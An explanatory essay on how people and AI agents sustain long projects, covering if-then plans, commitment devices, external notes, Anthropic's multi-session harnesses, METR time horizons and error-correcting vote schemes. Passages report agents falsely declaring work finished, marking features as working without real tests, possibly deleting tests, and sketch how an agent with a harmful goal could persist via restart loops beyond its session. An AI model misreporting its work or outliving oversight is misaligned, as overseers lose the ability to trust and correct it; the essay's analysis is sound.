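Someone can intend to write a book without deciding when to write. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, settles this by linking a situation to an action. In *Setting One's Mind on Action*, Gollwitzer (2015) gives the example of a person with a long writing project who decides that whenever she sits down at her computer, she will immediately continue with the manuscript.

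Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined the tests of such plans and examined how they work. They found that forming a plan makes the chosen situation easier to notice and the response to it more automatic, so the person doesn't have to remember the goal at the right moment or decide again whether to act on it. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) report that the evidence came from 94 independent studies with over 8,000 participants. On average, people with an if-then plan did better than people with only the goal by 0.65 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a plan one sentence long, and nearly twice the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found for strengthening intentions, though the two reviews cover different experiments.

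Across 642 tests, the average effect ranges from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and it is larger when people really want the goal, state the plan in the if-then form and rehearse it. An if-then plan also helps with only a small part of a long project. It can get the writer to open the manuscript each morning, but it can't help her work out which chapter is going wrong, and a plan tied to the computer on her desk fails when she is travelling.

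A habit also starts an action without a fresh decision, but it comes from repetition. Someone who has written after breakfast for years may find herself at the desk before she has thought about the book. An if-then plan can work from the day she makes it, whereas a habit takes time to build, and until then she still depends on resolve, reminders or a plan. Once established, a habit takes very little effort to keep up, so it can outlast its purpose. A writer may keep revising the same chapter every morning because that is what she does in the mornings. Unlike an intention, a habit is tied to a setting rather than a goal, so it helps with long-term goals only as long as somebody checks that it still serves them.

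### Deadlines and other commitments

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes abandoning a plan later or makes it impossible. It differs from an intention or a habit because it changes what happens to the person who lapses. Suppose the person in Crawford's example agrees on Monday to pay a fine of 4 units at once if she hasn't done the job by Tuesday night. On Tuesday, doing the job is still worth −2, but skipping it would mean paying the fine. Even if she tells herself that she will do it on Wednesday, which is worth +1, the total for skipping is −3, so she does the job on Tuesday. She was happy to agree on Monday because she expected never to pay the fine.

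In 2002, the economists Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether people will bind themselves in this way and whether it helps. Crawford describes two of their experiments. In the first, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers and lost 1% of the grade for every day late. One section had evenly spaced deadlines, while the 51 participants in the other could set their own. Nothing stopped them from finishing early, so anyone who only wanted flexibility should have chosen the last day of term for all three papers. But 37 of them set earlier deadlines. On average these fell 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of term.

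The section with imposed deadlines got an average grade of 89, and the section that chose its own got 86. These were different sections of a course, so something other than the deadlines could explain the three-point gap. The second experiment is more persuasive. People had three weeks to proofread three deliberately unreadable texts, again with a penalty for lateness. Those given a deadline every seven days did best, those who set their own came next, and those with a single deadline at the end did worst. People seem to know they need deadlines but not how to set them well.

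Deadlines affect when people finish. In a classroom survey by Buehler and his colleagues, students said they completed about three quarters of their projects on the day they were due. A deadline can therefore hold a person to a plan without making her work steadily, because she may do nothing for weeks and then everything in two days. That can work for a term paper, but a project as long as a dictionary needs many deadlines along the way.

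Other devices work by putting something out of reach. In Laibson's model of saving, a person owns an asset that takes time to sell, so to spend the money he would have to start the sale before the temptation arrives. He is more patient at that point because he is choosing for his future self. Laibson suggested that new financial products may have helped to lower saving in the United States by making such assets easy to turn into cash.

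Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's "Save More Tomorrow" plan is a gentler arrangement. Employees agree now to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, and they can leave at any time. Crawford reports that 78% of the workers joined, and 80% of those stayed through four pay rises. Over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. People who join a savings plan probably want to save more already, so the plan may not have caused the whole increase. Still, it avoids present bias because people agree to give up only future money, and then keep putting off the effort of leaving. The same inertia can also work against them. Crawford describes gym members who paid $75 a month and went about four times, or $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. Many kept paying for some time after they stopped going.

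Crawford remarks on how few arrangements exist purely for commitment, which is odd if people know their own weakness. He mentions a website, set up by two behavioural economists, where people stake money on their own promises, and an alarm clock that runs away from its owner. One possible explanation is that people are naive about their present bias. A naive person expects to behave well without a commitment, so she would accept one that was free, as Monday's fine seemed to be, but would not pay for one.

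Most commitment is a side effect of something people want for other reasons, such as a mortgage with compulsory monthly payments. A job may be the most important case. Laibson (2018), in lecture slides, quotes a description of factory discipline in which workers give up control of their labour for fixed hours each day in return for a wage. The employer then sets the pace. Murray was in a milder version of this position, since he had a contract with a publisher who kept pressing him for copy.

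### Instructions and restart loops for AI agents

A person who decides on Monday to write a book still intends to write it on Tuesday, unless she reconsiders. An AI agent has a more basic problem than drift, because each new session starts without a goal until the model reads one. Harnesses therefore usually have the model begin every session by reading a file of standing instructions, which states the goal, the rules of the work and what counts as finished.

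Such a file partly serves as an intention, because the agent can treat the goal as settled in each session and work out how to reach it. The file can also hold if-then plans, such as a rule that if a test fails, the agent must repair the fault before adding anything new. This helps with forgetting, but it does nothing to make the model follow what it has read. If the agent can edit the file, as it could in Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project, an agent that goes wrong in one session can change the plan for all the later ones. A file that only people can edit is closer to a commitment device.

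The other counterpart is a restart loop, a short program that starts the agent again whenever it stops, usually with the same instructions, until some condition is met or the permitted number of runs is used up. The project in which Claude built a compiler used one. Its human equivalent is the publisher who keeps asking for copy. A commitment device works by making a person dread losing money, but a restart loop keeps the work going without having to make stopping unpleasant for the agent.

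A mistaken belief about how much work remains, or how much room is left in the context window, is enough to explain the early stops that Anthropic's engineers reported, without assuming that the agent is lazy or impatient. Present bias is different, because the person in Crawford's example knows that the job isn't done.

The two problems need different remedies. If an agent wrongly believes it has finished, a list of missing features would help more than a restart, because the next session may look at the same half-built program and make the same mistake. Such a list does little for a present-biased person, who needs a deadline or a fine. An experiment could tell the two problems apart by giving an agent a tedious job and letting it leave the work to a later session. An impatient agent would schedule the job for later, then postpone it again when that session came. A mistaken agent would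 do the job as soon as it learned the job was unfinished.

Early stopping nearly disappeared from one Claude model to the next, which is also evidence against impatience as the cause. People have shown no such improvement. Steel quotes the Greek poet Hesiod, who warned farmers in about 800 BC not to put their work off until tomorrow and the day after.

Agents resemble people more closely in underestimating how long work will take. The agents that tried to build a whole application in one session were like the students who planned to finish their theses in a month. But the students could have learned from their own past delays and didn't, while a new session has no memory of earlier delays. The instruction that removed the optimism in the experiment by Buehler and his colleagues would be easy to copy. A harness could record how much each session planned to do and how much it did, and show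 those figures to the next session before it plans. It would take an experiment to find out whether models would use the figures better than people do.

At the end of his 1992 article, Bratman reached a different conclusion about artificial planners than about people. A reflective person can't easily ignore an obvious reason to abandon a plan, but a machine's designer only has to work out which policy of reconsideration is best in the long run and build it in. If the best policy is McClennen's, the machine can stick to a plan that a sensible person would abandon. A restart loop is a crude form of such a policy. It will send an agent back to a task that is impossible or no longer wanted, unless the designer has also given it a good rule for stopping.

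This both weakens and supports the reassuring argument. An agent with a harmful long-horizon goal might not need most of the devices in this section, since they overcome a reluctance it may not have. It would need its goal written where later sessions would read it, and something to start those sessions. A restart loop takes only a few lines of code, so a model that can build a compiler could write one. But the agent would also need permission to run programs after its own session had ended, and access to a model for those programs to call. At present, people usually control both and can refuse or withdraw them.

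## Written records as a substitute for memory

An agent that finds its goal in a file still doesn't know what happened in earlier sessions, which attempts failed or what to do next. People have a milder form of this problem when they return to a project after months away, and they usually deal with it by keeping notes. External memory is information stored outside a person's head or a model and looked up instead of remembered. Examples include shopping lists and the paper slips used to compile the Oxford English Dictionary.

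### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a record of this kind can be part of someone's mind. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too.

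Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned where the museum was by reading it. They think this explanation adds a needless step, since Otto turns to his notebook as automatically as Inga turns to her memory.

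The claim depends on how Otto uses his notebook, so it doesn't extend to every book a person owns. He always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily and trusts what he reads there without checking. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary.

The main objection is that using a resource doesn't make it part of the mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made this argument in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001). Someone with a broken leg may need crutches to walk, but the crutches are not part of his leg. Similarly, Otto may need his notebook to find the museum even though all his thinking happens in his head. A defender can reply that the argument rests on the notebook having the same role as Inga's memory, not on Otto's dependence on it. Critics then dispute that the role is the same, because human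 memories fade, blend together and change when people recall them, and written notes don't.

For long projects, it makes little difference whether a model and its files can form one agent that remembers, as Clark and Chalmers's view implies, or the model is forgetful and has good notes, as their critics would say. The same work gets done either way. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are more useful, because they describe what a record needs to replace memory. Otto would miss the exhibition if he left the notebook at home or couldn't find the page. His automatic trust makes the notebook quick to use, but he would also follow a wrong address without questioning it.

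### People with severe memory loss

The patient JC came close to living as Otto does. A brain haemorrhage at age 20 left him with severe amnesia. *Coping with Amnesia* (1997), which he wrote with Hughes and the neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson, traces how he gradually built a system of diaries, notes and other aids. The system allowed him to live independently, even though his memory did not recover.

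JC is a single, unusually successful case. Many people with poor memories own a diary but forget to look at it. A reminder that arrives by itself avoids this problem, and Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2001) tested one such system, NeuroPage, in *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*. NeuroPage sent reminders to a pager at set times, such as to take a pill or leave for an appointment. The trial began with 143 people who had problems with memory, planning or attention, most of them after a brain injury. Half, chosen at random, had the pager for seven weeks while the others waited, and then the two groups swapped.

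Of those who completed the trial, more than 80% did significantly better at everyday tasks with the pager than before they had it. The swap makes it unlikely that recovery alone explains the improvement. Most of them kept much of the improvement for at least seven weeks after giving the pager back, perhaps because the reminders had helped them form routines.

JC's case suggests that losing the ability to form new memories does less damage to long-term activity than one might expect, if other abilities survive. He still had his intelligence and what he had learned before the haemorrhage. A language model also keeps what it learned in training when a session ends. However, people with amnesia can usually still acquire habits through repetition, including the habit of checking a diary. An agent doesn't carry habits from one session to the next unless someone retrains the model, so it is no more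 used to reading its notes in its hundredth session than in its first.

The harness therefore has to prompt the model every time, much as the pager did. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets Claude keep files between conversations, gives an example. When a developer switches the feature on, the software adds an instruction, in capital letters, to check the memory directory before doing anything else. It also adds an instruction to assume that the context window might be reset at any moment, so anything unrecorded could be lost.

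### Handing work to someone else

JC wrote his notes for himself and could rely on his own phrasing. A handoff to someone else is harder because the reader may not know what the writer took for granted. Hospital doctors make these handoffs at every change of shift, when one passes a ward of patients to another.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) is a study of I-PASS, a programme to improve these handoffs at nine children's hospitals in North America. The programme's name comes from a list of what each handoff should contain: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, a plan for what might go wrong, and a synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back and asks questions. The hospitals also trained their junior doctors, and senior staff watched them and gave feedback.

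Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after the programme began, and errors that harmed patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken part of the handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so longer conversations don't explain the improvement.

The study compared each hospital before and after it introduced the programme and had no control hospitals, so other changes may have contributed. But unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the later patients were healthier. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Because the programme combined several measures, the results can't show how much the list itself contributed.

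The incoming doctor has a whole shift to work in and can question the person who is leaving. Participants in relay programming had neither advantage. Each worked on a problem briefly, left notes, and passed it to someone who had never seen it before. Ought (2018), a progress update from a research organization that studied how to divide up difficult thinking, describes Relay as a short exploratory project with its own web application.

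Groups did not find the mathematical programming problems easy to solve this way. One participant could pick up some of them quickly and continue. For other problems, he found a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it could take ten minutes, which left him no time even to rewrite it for the next person. He made the most progress when someone had identified a piece of work he could do without understanding the rest. In one problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, and he could write that in ten minutes.

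The failures don't show that the problems were impossible to divide. An organizer thought the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software might equally have been responsible, and drew no general conclusion. Still, readers of the ten-page document needed to know where to start, even though it was a thorough record. The participant's experience fits the design of I-PASS, which lists things to do separately.

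### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's engineers needed their agents to carry a software project from one session to the next. The agents either tried to build a whole application in one session or found a half-built one and declared it finished. On 26 November 2025, the engineers published a harness that dealt with both failures mainly through written records, an idea they took from what effective software engineers do every day.

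The first session is for setup and uses the same model as the later ones, but with different instructions. If the user asks for a copy of the claude.ai chat website, the agent expands the request into a list of more than 200 features. Anthropic's example entry, for a button that starts a new chat, describes how to test the button: click it, check that a new conversation opens with the welcome screen, and check that the conversation appears in the sidebar.

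Every feature on the list starts out marked "failing". An agent that finds a half-built website in a later session therefore also finds, say, 120 features still marked failing, so it has a reason not to declare the project complete. The list also lets the agent attempt one feature at a time rather than the whole website.

An agent could get around this system by deleting difficult features from the list. According to the software company ZenML's summary of the work, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the engineers instructed the agent that removing or editing the tests was unacceptable. They also stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to make improper changes to it than to an ordinary text document.

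The setup session creates three other records. The first is a script that starts the application, so later sessions don't have to work out how to run it. The second is a progress file in which each session writes what it has done. The third is a version history, kept with a program called Git, which stores each saved state of the code with a short description of what changed. If a session breaks something, the next one can see what changed and go back to an earlier state. The progress file and the version history replace the guesswork that used to take up much of the next session's time.

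In each later session, the agent first looks at the project's files, reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent history, and starts the application. Before it adds anything, it runs a basic test, which for the chat website means sending a message and checking that a reply comes back. The test catches faults that the previous session left, before new work makes them harder to find.

The agent then works on only one feature, so that it is less likely to run out of space halfway through several. At the end it has to leave code with no major bugs, update the progress file and save the changes in the history. The engineers wanted the next agent to be able to start a new feature without first cleaning up an unrelated mess.

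The remaining failure was that the model often marked features as working after changing the code and running a few narrow tests, when a person using the website would have seen that they didn't work. The engineers gave it a tool for controlling a web browser and told it to try each feature as a user would. ZenML reports that this helped a good deal, but the tool couldn't detect some of the browser's own pop-up messages, and features that depended on them had more bugs.

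The engineers did not report how often projects succeeded with and without the harness, or how much each part of it contributed. Their account is good evidence of how the agents failed, which they observed directly, but weaker evidence about the remedies. The projects were also web applications, where a test can usually show whether a feature works. A historian could keep a list of chapters marked "unfinished" but would have no comparable test for when to change the mark.

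### Summaries and fresh starts

When the context window fills up, a harness can compact it so that the same session continues from a summary, much as a person might condense their own notes halfway through a job. Or it can reset the window and give a new session a handoff with the state of the work and the next steps, as a person would when passing the job to a colleague.

Compaction keeps more continuity than a reset, but Anthropic found that only a reset stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early. After a reset, the new session lacked anything the handoff left out. Resets also made the harness slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

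Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency to wrap up early as its context window filled, so in a later harness an engineer let the agents run in one continuous session, with automatic compaction and no resets. Anthropic's November post had reported that compaction was not enough even for Opus 4.5, but in that case the model had only a brief request to work from, and it failed by attempting too much or misjudging how much work remained. A model can still make those mistakes even if it doesn't wrap up early. The later harness still relied on written records. It divided planning, building and testing among separate agents, which communicated through files, and the planning agent expanded the user's brief request into a full but high-level specification.

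Models have also become better at deciding what to record. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction the engineers allowed it. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The newer models were probably better at searching too, so better summaries may explain only part of the difference. In a cleaner comparison, which used only Sonnet 4.5, adding a folder for notes raised accuracy on a related test from 60.4% to 67.2%.

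The notes also became more useful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a Pokémon video game, it copied down what other characters told it. After 14,000 steps it had 31 files, including two with nearly the same information about caterpillars, and it was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had only 10 files, sorted into folders, and had won three of the game's badges. One file contained lessons from its own mistakes, such as how to beat an opponent that had repeatedly put its team to sleep. Opus 4.6 is a better player in other ways, so its progress wasn't due only to its notes. But a player with no other memory would clearly learn more from Opus 4.6's notes than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

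### Ten days with one visit a day

Records can keep an agent going for longer than the few hours that most of these builds took. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project at Salesforce, a software company, in which a person checked on the agent once a day. The agent had to reproduce a published result about training AI models by trial and error. Such training can collapse when a model learns from attempts made by a version of itself that is too old. The published work claimed that a mathematical correction prevents this.

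The harness woke the main agent at intervals the agent chose. Each time, the agent read the project's state from files, applied rules it had written in advance, decided what to do and wrote the new state back. A software check prevented the session from ending until the agent had saved the new state. Other sessions ran the experiments and reported to the main agent.

After every reset or summary, the main agent read its files in a fixed order: the latest statement of where things stood, the person's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the experiments in progress. It also had a journal that it could add to but not change. If the journal was more recent than the statement, the agent trusted the journal. The main agent could read at most forty lines of any log itself, and other sessions had to summarize the rest. A relay participant with a ten-page document could have used a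 similar rule.

Over the ten days, the main agent woke 211 times and went through 47 context resets. It ran about 40 experiments and reproduced the result with models of two sizes. It referred matters to the person 25 times, and Nijkamp and colleagues also count nine decisions that only the person could make. The agent saved the person's answers and read them each time it woke, so it didn't have to ask the same question again.

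Two or three requests a day is little supervision for a research project of this size, but it means the agent was not working alone. The researchers had also designed the harness, chosen the task and set a limit on computing time, and the agent used about three quarters of that limit. They call the project an existence proof because it was a single run with nothing to compare it with. It shows that an agent can continue a project through dozens of resets, but not how often a similar agent would succeed.

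The project succeeded overall, but one small failure showed that a written instruction does not ensure that later sessions will follow it. A session that was watching an experiment stopped before the experiment had finished, which could leave expensive computers idle until the main agent next ran. The main agent added a rule against this to the instructions for every such session, but it happened again. The rule then became part of the software, which prevented a session from stopping while it was responsible for a running experiment, and the problem did not recur.

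### Where records fail

A false record can be worse than none, because it stops people from checking for themselves. If one session wrongly marks a feature as working, the next will leave it alone. In its notes on the Pokémon game, Opus 4.6 wrote that a certain wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID" along its whole length. An accurate note would have saved every later session from walking into the wall, but if the agent had missed a gap, the note would have kept them all from finding it.

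Nijkamp and colleagues guarded against this by requiring every number in a summary to name the file it came from, so that a later session could check it. Anthropic took another approach in 2026, when it introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored notes for patterns, such as a recurring mistake, and then revises the notes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. A developer who reviews the changes can catch an error before later sessions rely on it, but only if they know enough to recognize it.

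Records also fail when nobody reads them. Short records are more likely to be read, but they leave out more. One remedy is to keep a summary and also store the complete log outside the context window. In Anthropic's system for running long tasks, an agent can reread the events just before a particular moment. This works well if the agent knows that something is missing, but an agent whose summary never mentioned a problem has no reason to search the log for it.

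Even a complete log contains only what someone put into words or a machine recorded. A doctor may feel uneasy about a patient without being able to say why, and skilled workers often know how to do things they couldn't explain in a note.

Summaries may also be more likely to leave out details that come up rarely. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that compaction can silently erase the limits an agent is supposed to respect. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear space on a company's computers and mentions once, at the beginning, that it must not touch the old backups. Every later step involves clearing space, so any reasonable summary will include that goal. But the backups may not come up again until the agent finds them, and by then the summary may no longer include the restriction. The agent would keep clearing space without it, so poor records could make an agent more dangerous without making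 it give up.

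## Breaking a long task into parts that can be checked

Good records let an agent resume a long task, but they don't stop it from making mistakes. Suppose every step of a task has to be right, and an agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time. The chance of 100 faultless steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of 1,000 faultless steps is about 0.004%.

The chance of having made a mistake grows with each step of a task. Better agents postpone this compounding error but don't eliminate it. An agent that made one mistake in 1,000 steps on average would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, but it would almost certainly make one within 10,000. People finish long projects by noticing mistakes and redoing the parts they affect, rather than by being nearly perfect. This takes much less work after decomposition, the division of a task into parts that people or agents can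 do and check separately.

### Two watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon illustrated the saving with a parable in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he answers a call, he loses all his work on that watch. Hora joins ten parts into a unit that holds together, then ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

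Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes one in 23,000 of the watches he starts. Most attempts end early, but he still adds an average of about 2.3 million parts for every watch he completes. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes 90% of those he starts. He needs about 1,170 additions per watch, so he works almost 2,000 times as fast as Tempus. Simon's own, rougher estimate was higher.

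Hora's advantage depends on seeing when a unit has failed. Suppose that a call left a hidden loose screw in the unit instead of making it fall apart. Hora would go on building with faulty units, and the chance that all 100 of his small units were sound would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, the same as Tempus's chance of a sound watch. Dividing the work helps only if someone can find and replace the bad part. In the parable, finding it takes no effort, but in most long projects somebody has to look for the errors, and that person can be wrong too.

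### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled human would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, for something that hasn't failed yet, the hazard rate. If it has a constant value λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

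S(t) = e^(−λt)

This chance is 0.5 at the 50% horizon, T₅₀, and 0.8 at the 80% horizon, T₈₀. Taking logarithms gives:

λT₅₀ = −ln 0.5 = 0.693

λT₈₀ = −ln 0.8 = 0.223

T₈₀ ÷ T₅₀ = 0.223 ÷ 0.693 = 0.322

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whatever the value of λ. An agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal stretches has a 51% chance of getting through all three. Ord's model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

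If the model is right, checking the parts would help an AI agent much as it helped Hora. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete an eight-hour task once in 256 attempts. If someone could divide the task into eight one-hour parts and check each one reliably, the agent would need two attempts per part on average, or 16 hours in total. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If one part were like the tasks GPT-5 failed every time in METR's tests, the agent would never finish, however many times it tried.

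Ord's prediction fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, reasonably well. The model's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. But the other models METR tested tended to differ from the prediction in the same direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

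Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from what a constant failure rate would predict. On the tasks METR was using in late 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. The actual ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.09.

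Some of this gap could be noise. METR had few long tasks, and its 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is not far from 27. But METR read both horizons off the same fitted curve, so if one had changed, the other probably would have too. METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models more precise.

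### What the mismatch leaves open

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change over time, and the rate fell for every model, so Ord no longer held that it was constant. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because a faster fall would have explained the gap between its two horizons, but its rate seemed to fall no faster than other models' did.

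But a mixture of easy and difficult tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a difficult one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It will complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The success rate falls by 30% over the first hour, 24% over the second and 19% over the third. The agent's hourly failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall because the longer tasks that the agent completes are more likely to be easy.

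Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Tasks that take a human the same time do differ in difficulty for an AI. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) puts AI time horizons 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software work. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

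Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's, however precisely measured, can't show whether an agent's failure rate rises during a task, because agents whose rate rises can produce the same curve as agents whose rate doesn't.

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls as the agent goes on, the two short runs are riskier because the agent goes through the riskier early period twice. Zhao made this comparison using METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, but did find evidence of a rising rate for the five best models in the older data. That result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer data it changes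 with how METR obtained the human completion times. It could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than the human times suggest.

How best to divide a task depends on whether the risk of failure rises or falls as the work goes on. If most failures happen near the beginning, each new part exposes the agent to that early risk again, and some of the benefit of dividing the task is lost. If the risk is steady or growing, shorter parts are better. The mismatch for Opus 4.5 is some evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show whether an agent's risk falls, stays steady or grows during a task.

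It also doesn't show how reliable agents are on very short tasks, which anyone planning to chain thousands of such tasks together would need to know. If agents fail at a constant rate, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Two other curves fit METR's data about equally well, and Ord notes that one of them gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other does.

### A million steps without an error

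Researchers can get around this uncertainty by making the parts so small that they can measure the error rate directly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so three disks take seven moves and 20 take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

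Meyerson and colleagues used a new language model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. No prompt included the full history of moves, so the context window never filled up.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong than right, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The chance that the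 right answer wins is therefore:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s steps, the chance that it wins every time is:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ˢ

At the 1% error rate from the beginning of this section, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 on a single vote, and each extra vote of lead multiplies them by 99. With a lead of three, the odds are about 970,000 to 1, so a million steps would contain about one error on average, and the chance of having none is 36%. With a lead of four, the odds are 96 million to 1, and the chance of completing a million steps without an error is 99%.

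The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In this example, raising the lead by one vote allows a task to be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. Each step takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes on average, so a million steps with a lead of four would need about 4.1 million calls. A billion steps with a lead of six would need about 6.1 billion calls and would succeed 99.9% of the time. That is about 1,500 times as many calls for a task 1,000 times as long.

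Voting works less well on larger parts, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do when each step can go wrong. By the paper's cost formula, giving each call 100 steps would roughly double the cost of a million-step task with a 1% error rate and a 90% target. Giving each call 1,000 steps would make the task about ten thousand times as expensive, because the system, like Tempus, would keep losing long stretches of work.

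The third part of the method was to discard any answer that was too long or had the wrong format, and ask again, before counting votes. The researchers had noticed that a confused model tended to repeat itself without making progress. In their main experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

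With a lead of three, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. A more advanced model would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if it had never made a mistake.

The long-horizon goal was in the strategy and in the program that passed the position along, so each call only had to make one move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues think this could make AI safer, because people can restrict what each small agent sees and does. But agents that each do something harmless could together carry out a harmful plan, so the safety of the whole system would depend on who wrote the plan and whether anyone examined it.

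The result depends on an unusual kind of task. The researchers gave the model a strategy that specified exactly how to choose each move, and every move had one correct answer. Each call needed only the position of the disks and the previous move. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models could follow a plan for a million steps, and deliberately did not test whether models could make one.

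They began to address that question in a smaller experiment, where agents proposed ways of splitting up multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit ones. But multiplication has exact answers and obvious ways of splitting it up, so this is much easier than dividing up the work of founding a company.

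### When the workers make the same mistake

Voting also requires that wrong answers be nearly independent. Correlated errors are mistakes that several workers tend to make together, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal them. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on just one of a million steps. With a lead of four, the right answer wins that step only about 16% of the time, so the whole task will probably fail even if every other step is perfect. Raising the lead to ten reduces that chance to under 2%, because more voting makes the more common answer more likely to win. Similarly, averaging attempts in the "Hot Mess" experiments did not reduce the consistent part of the error.

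The Hanoi run came close to this problem once. Most moves needed three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of a peg. Some answers came from reading the list of disks from the wrong end, which made disk 14 appear to be on top, so they put disk 13 on that peg. These answers had the same move but placed disk 13 at different positions in the new list, so they counted as two different answers. This split the wrong vote, and the right answer eventually won.

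Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding suspect answers helped mainly against errors of this sort. Overlong answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that rewording the question for each vote, or using different models, might help further.

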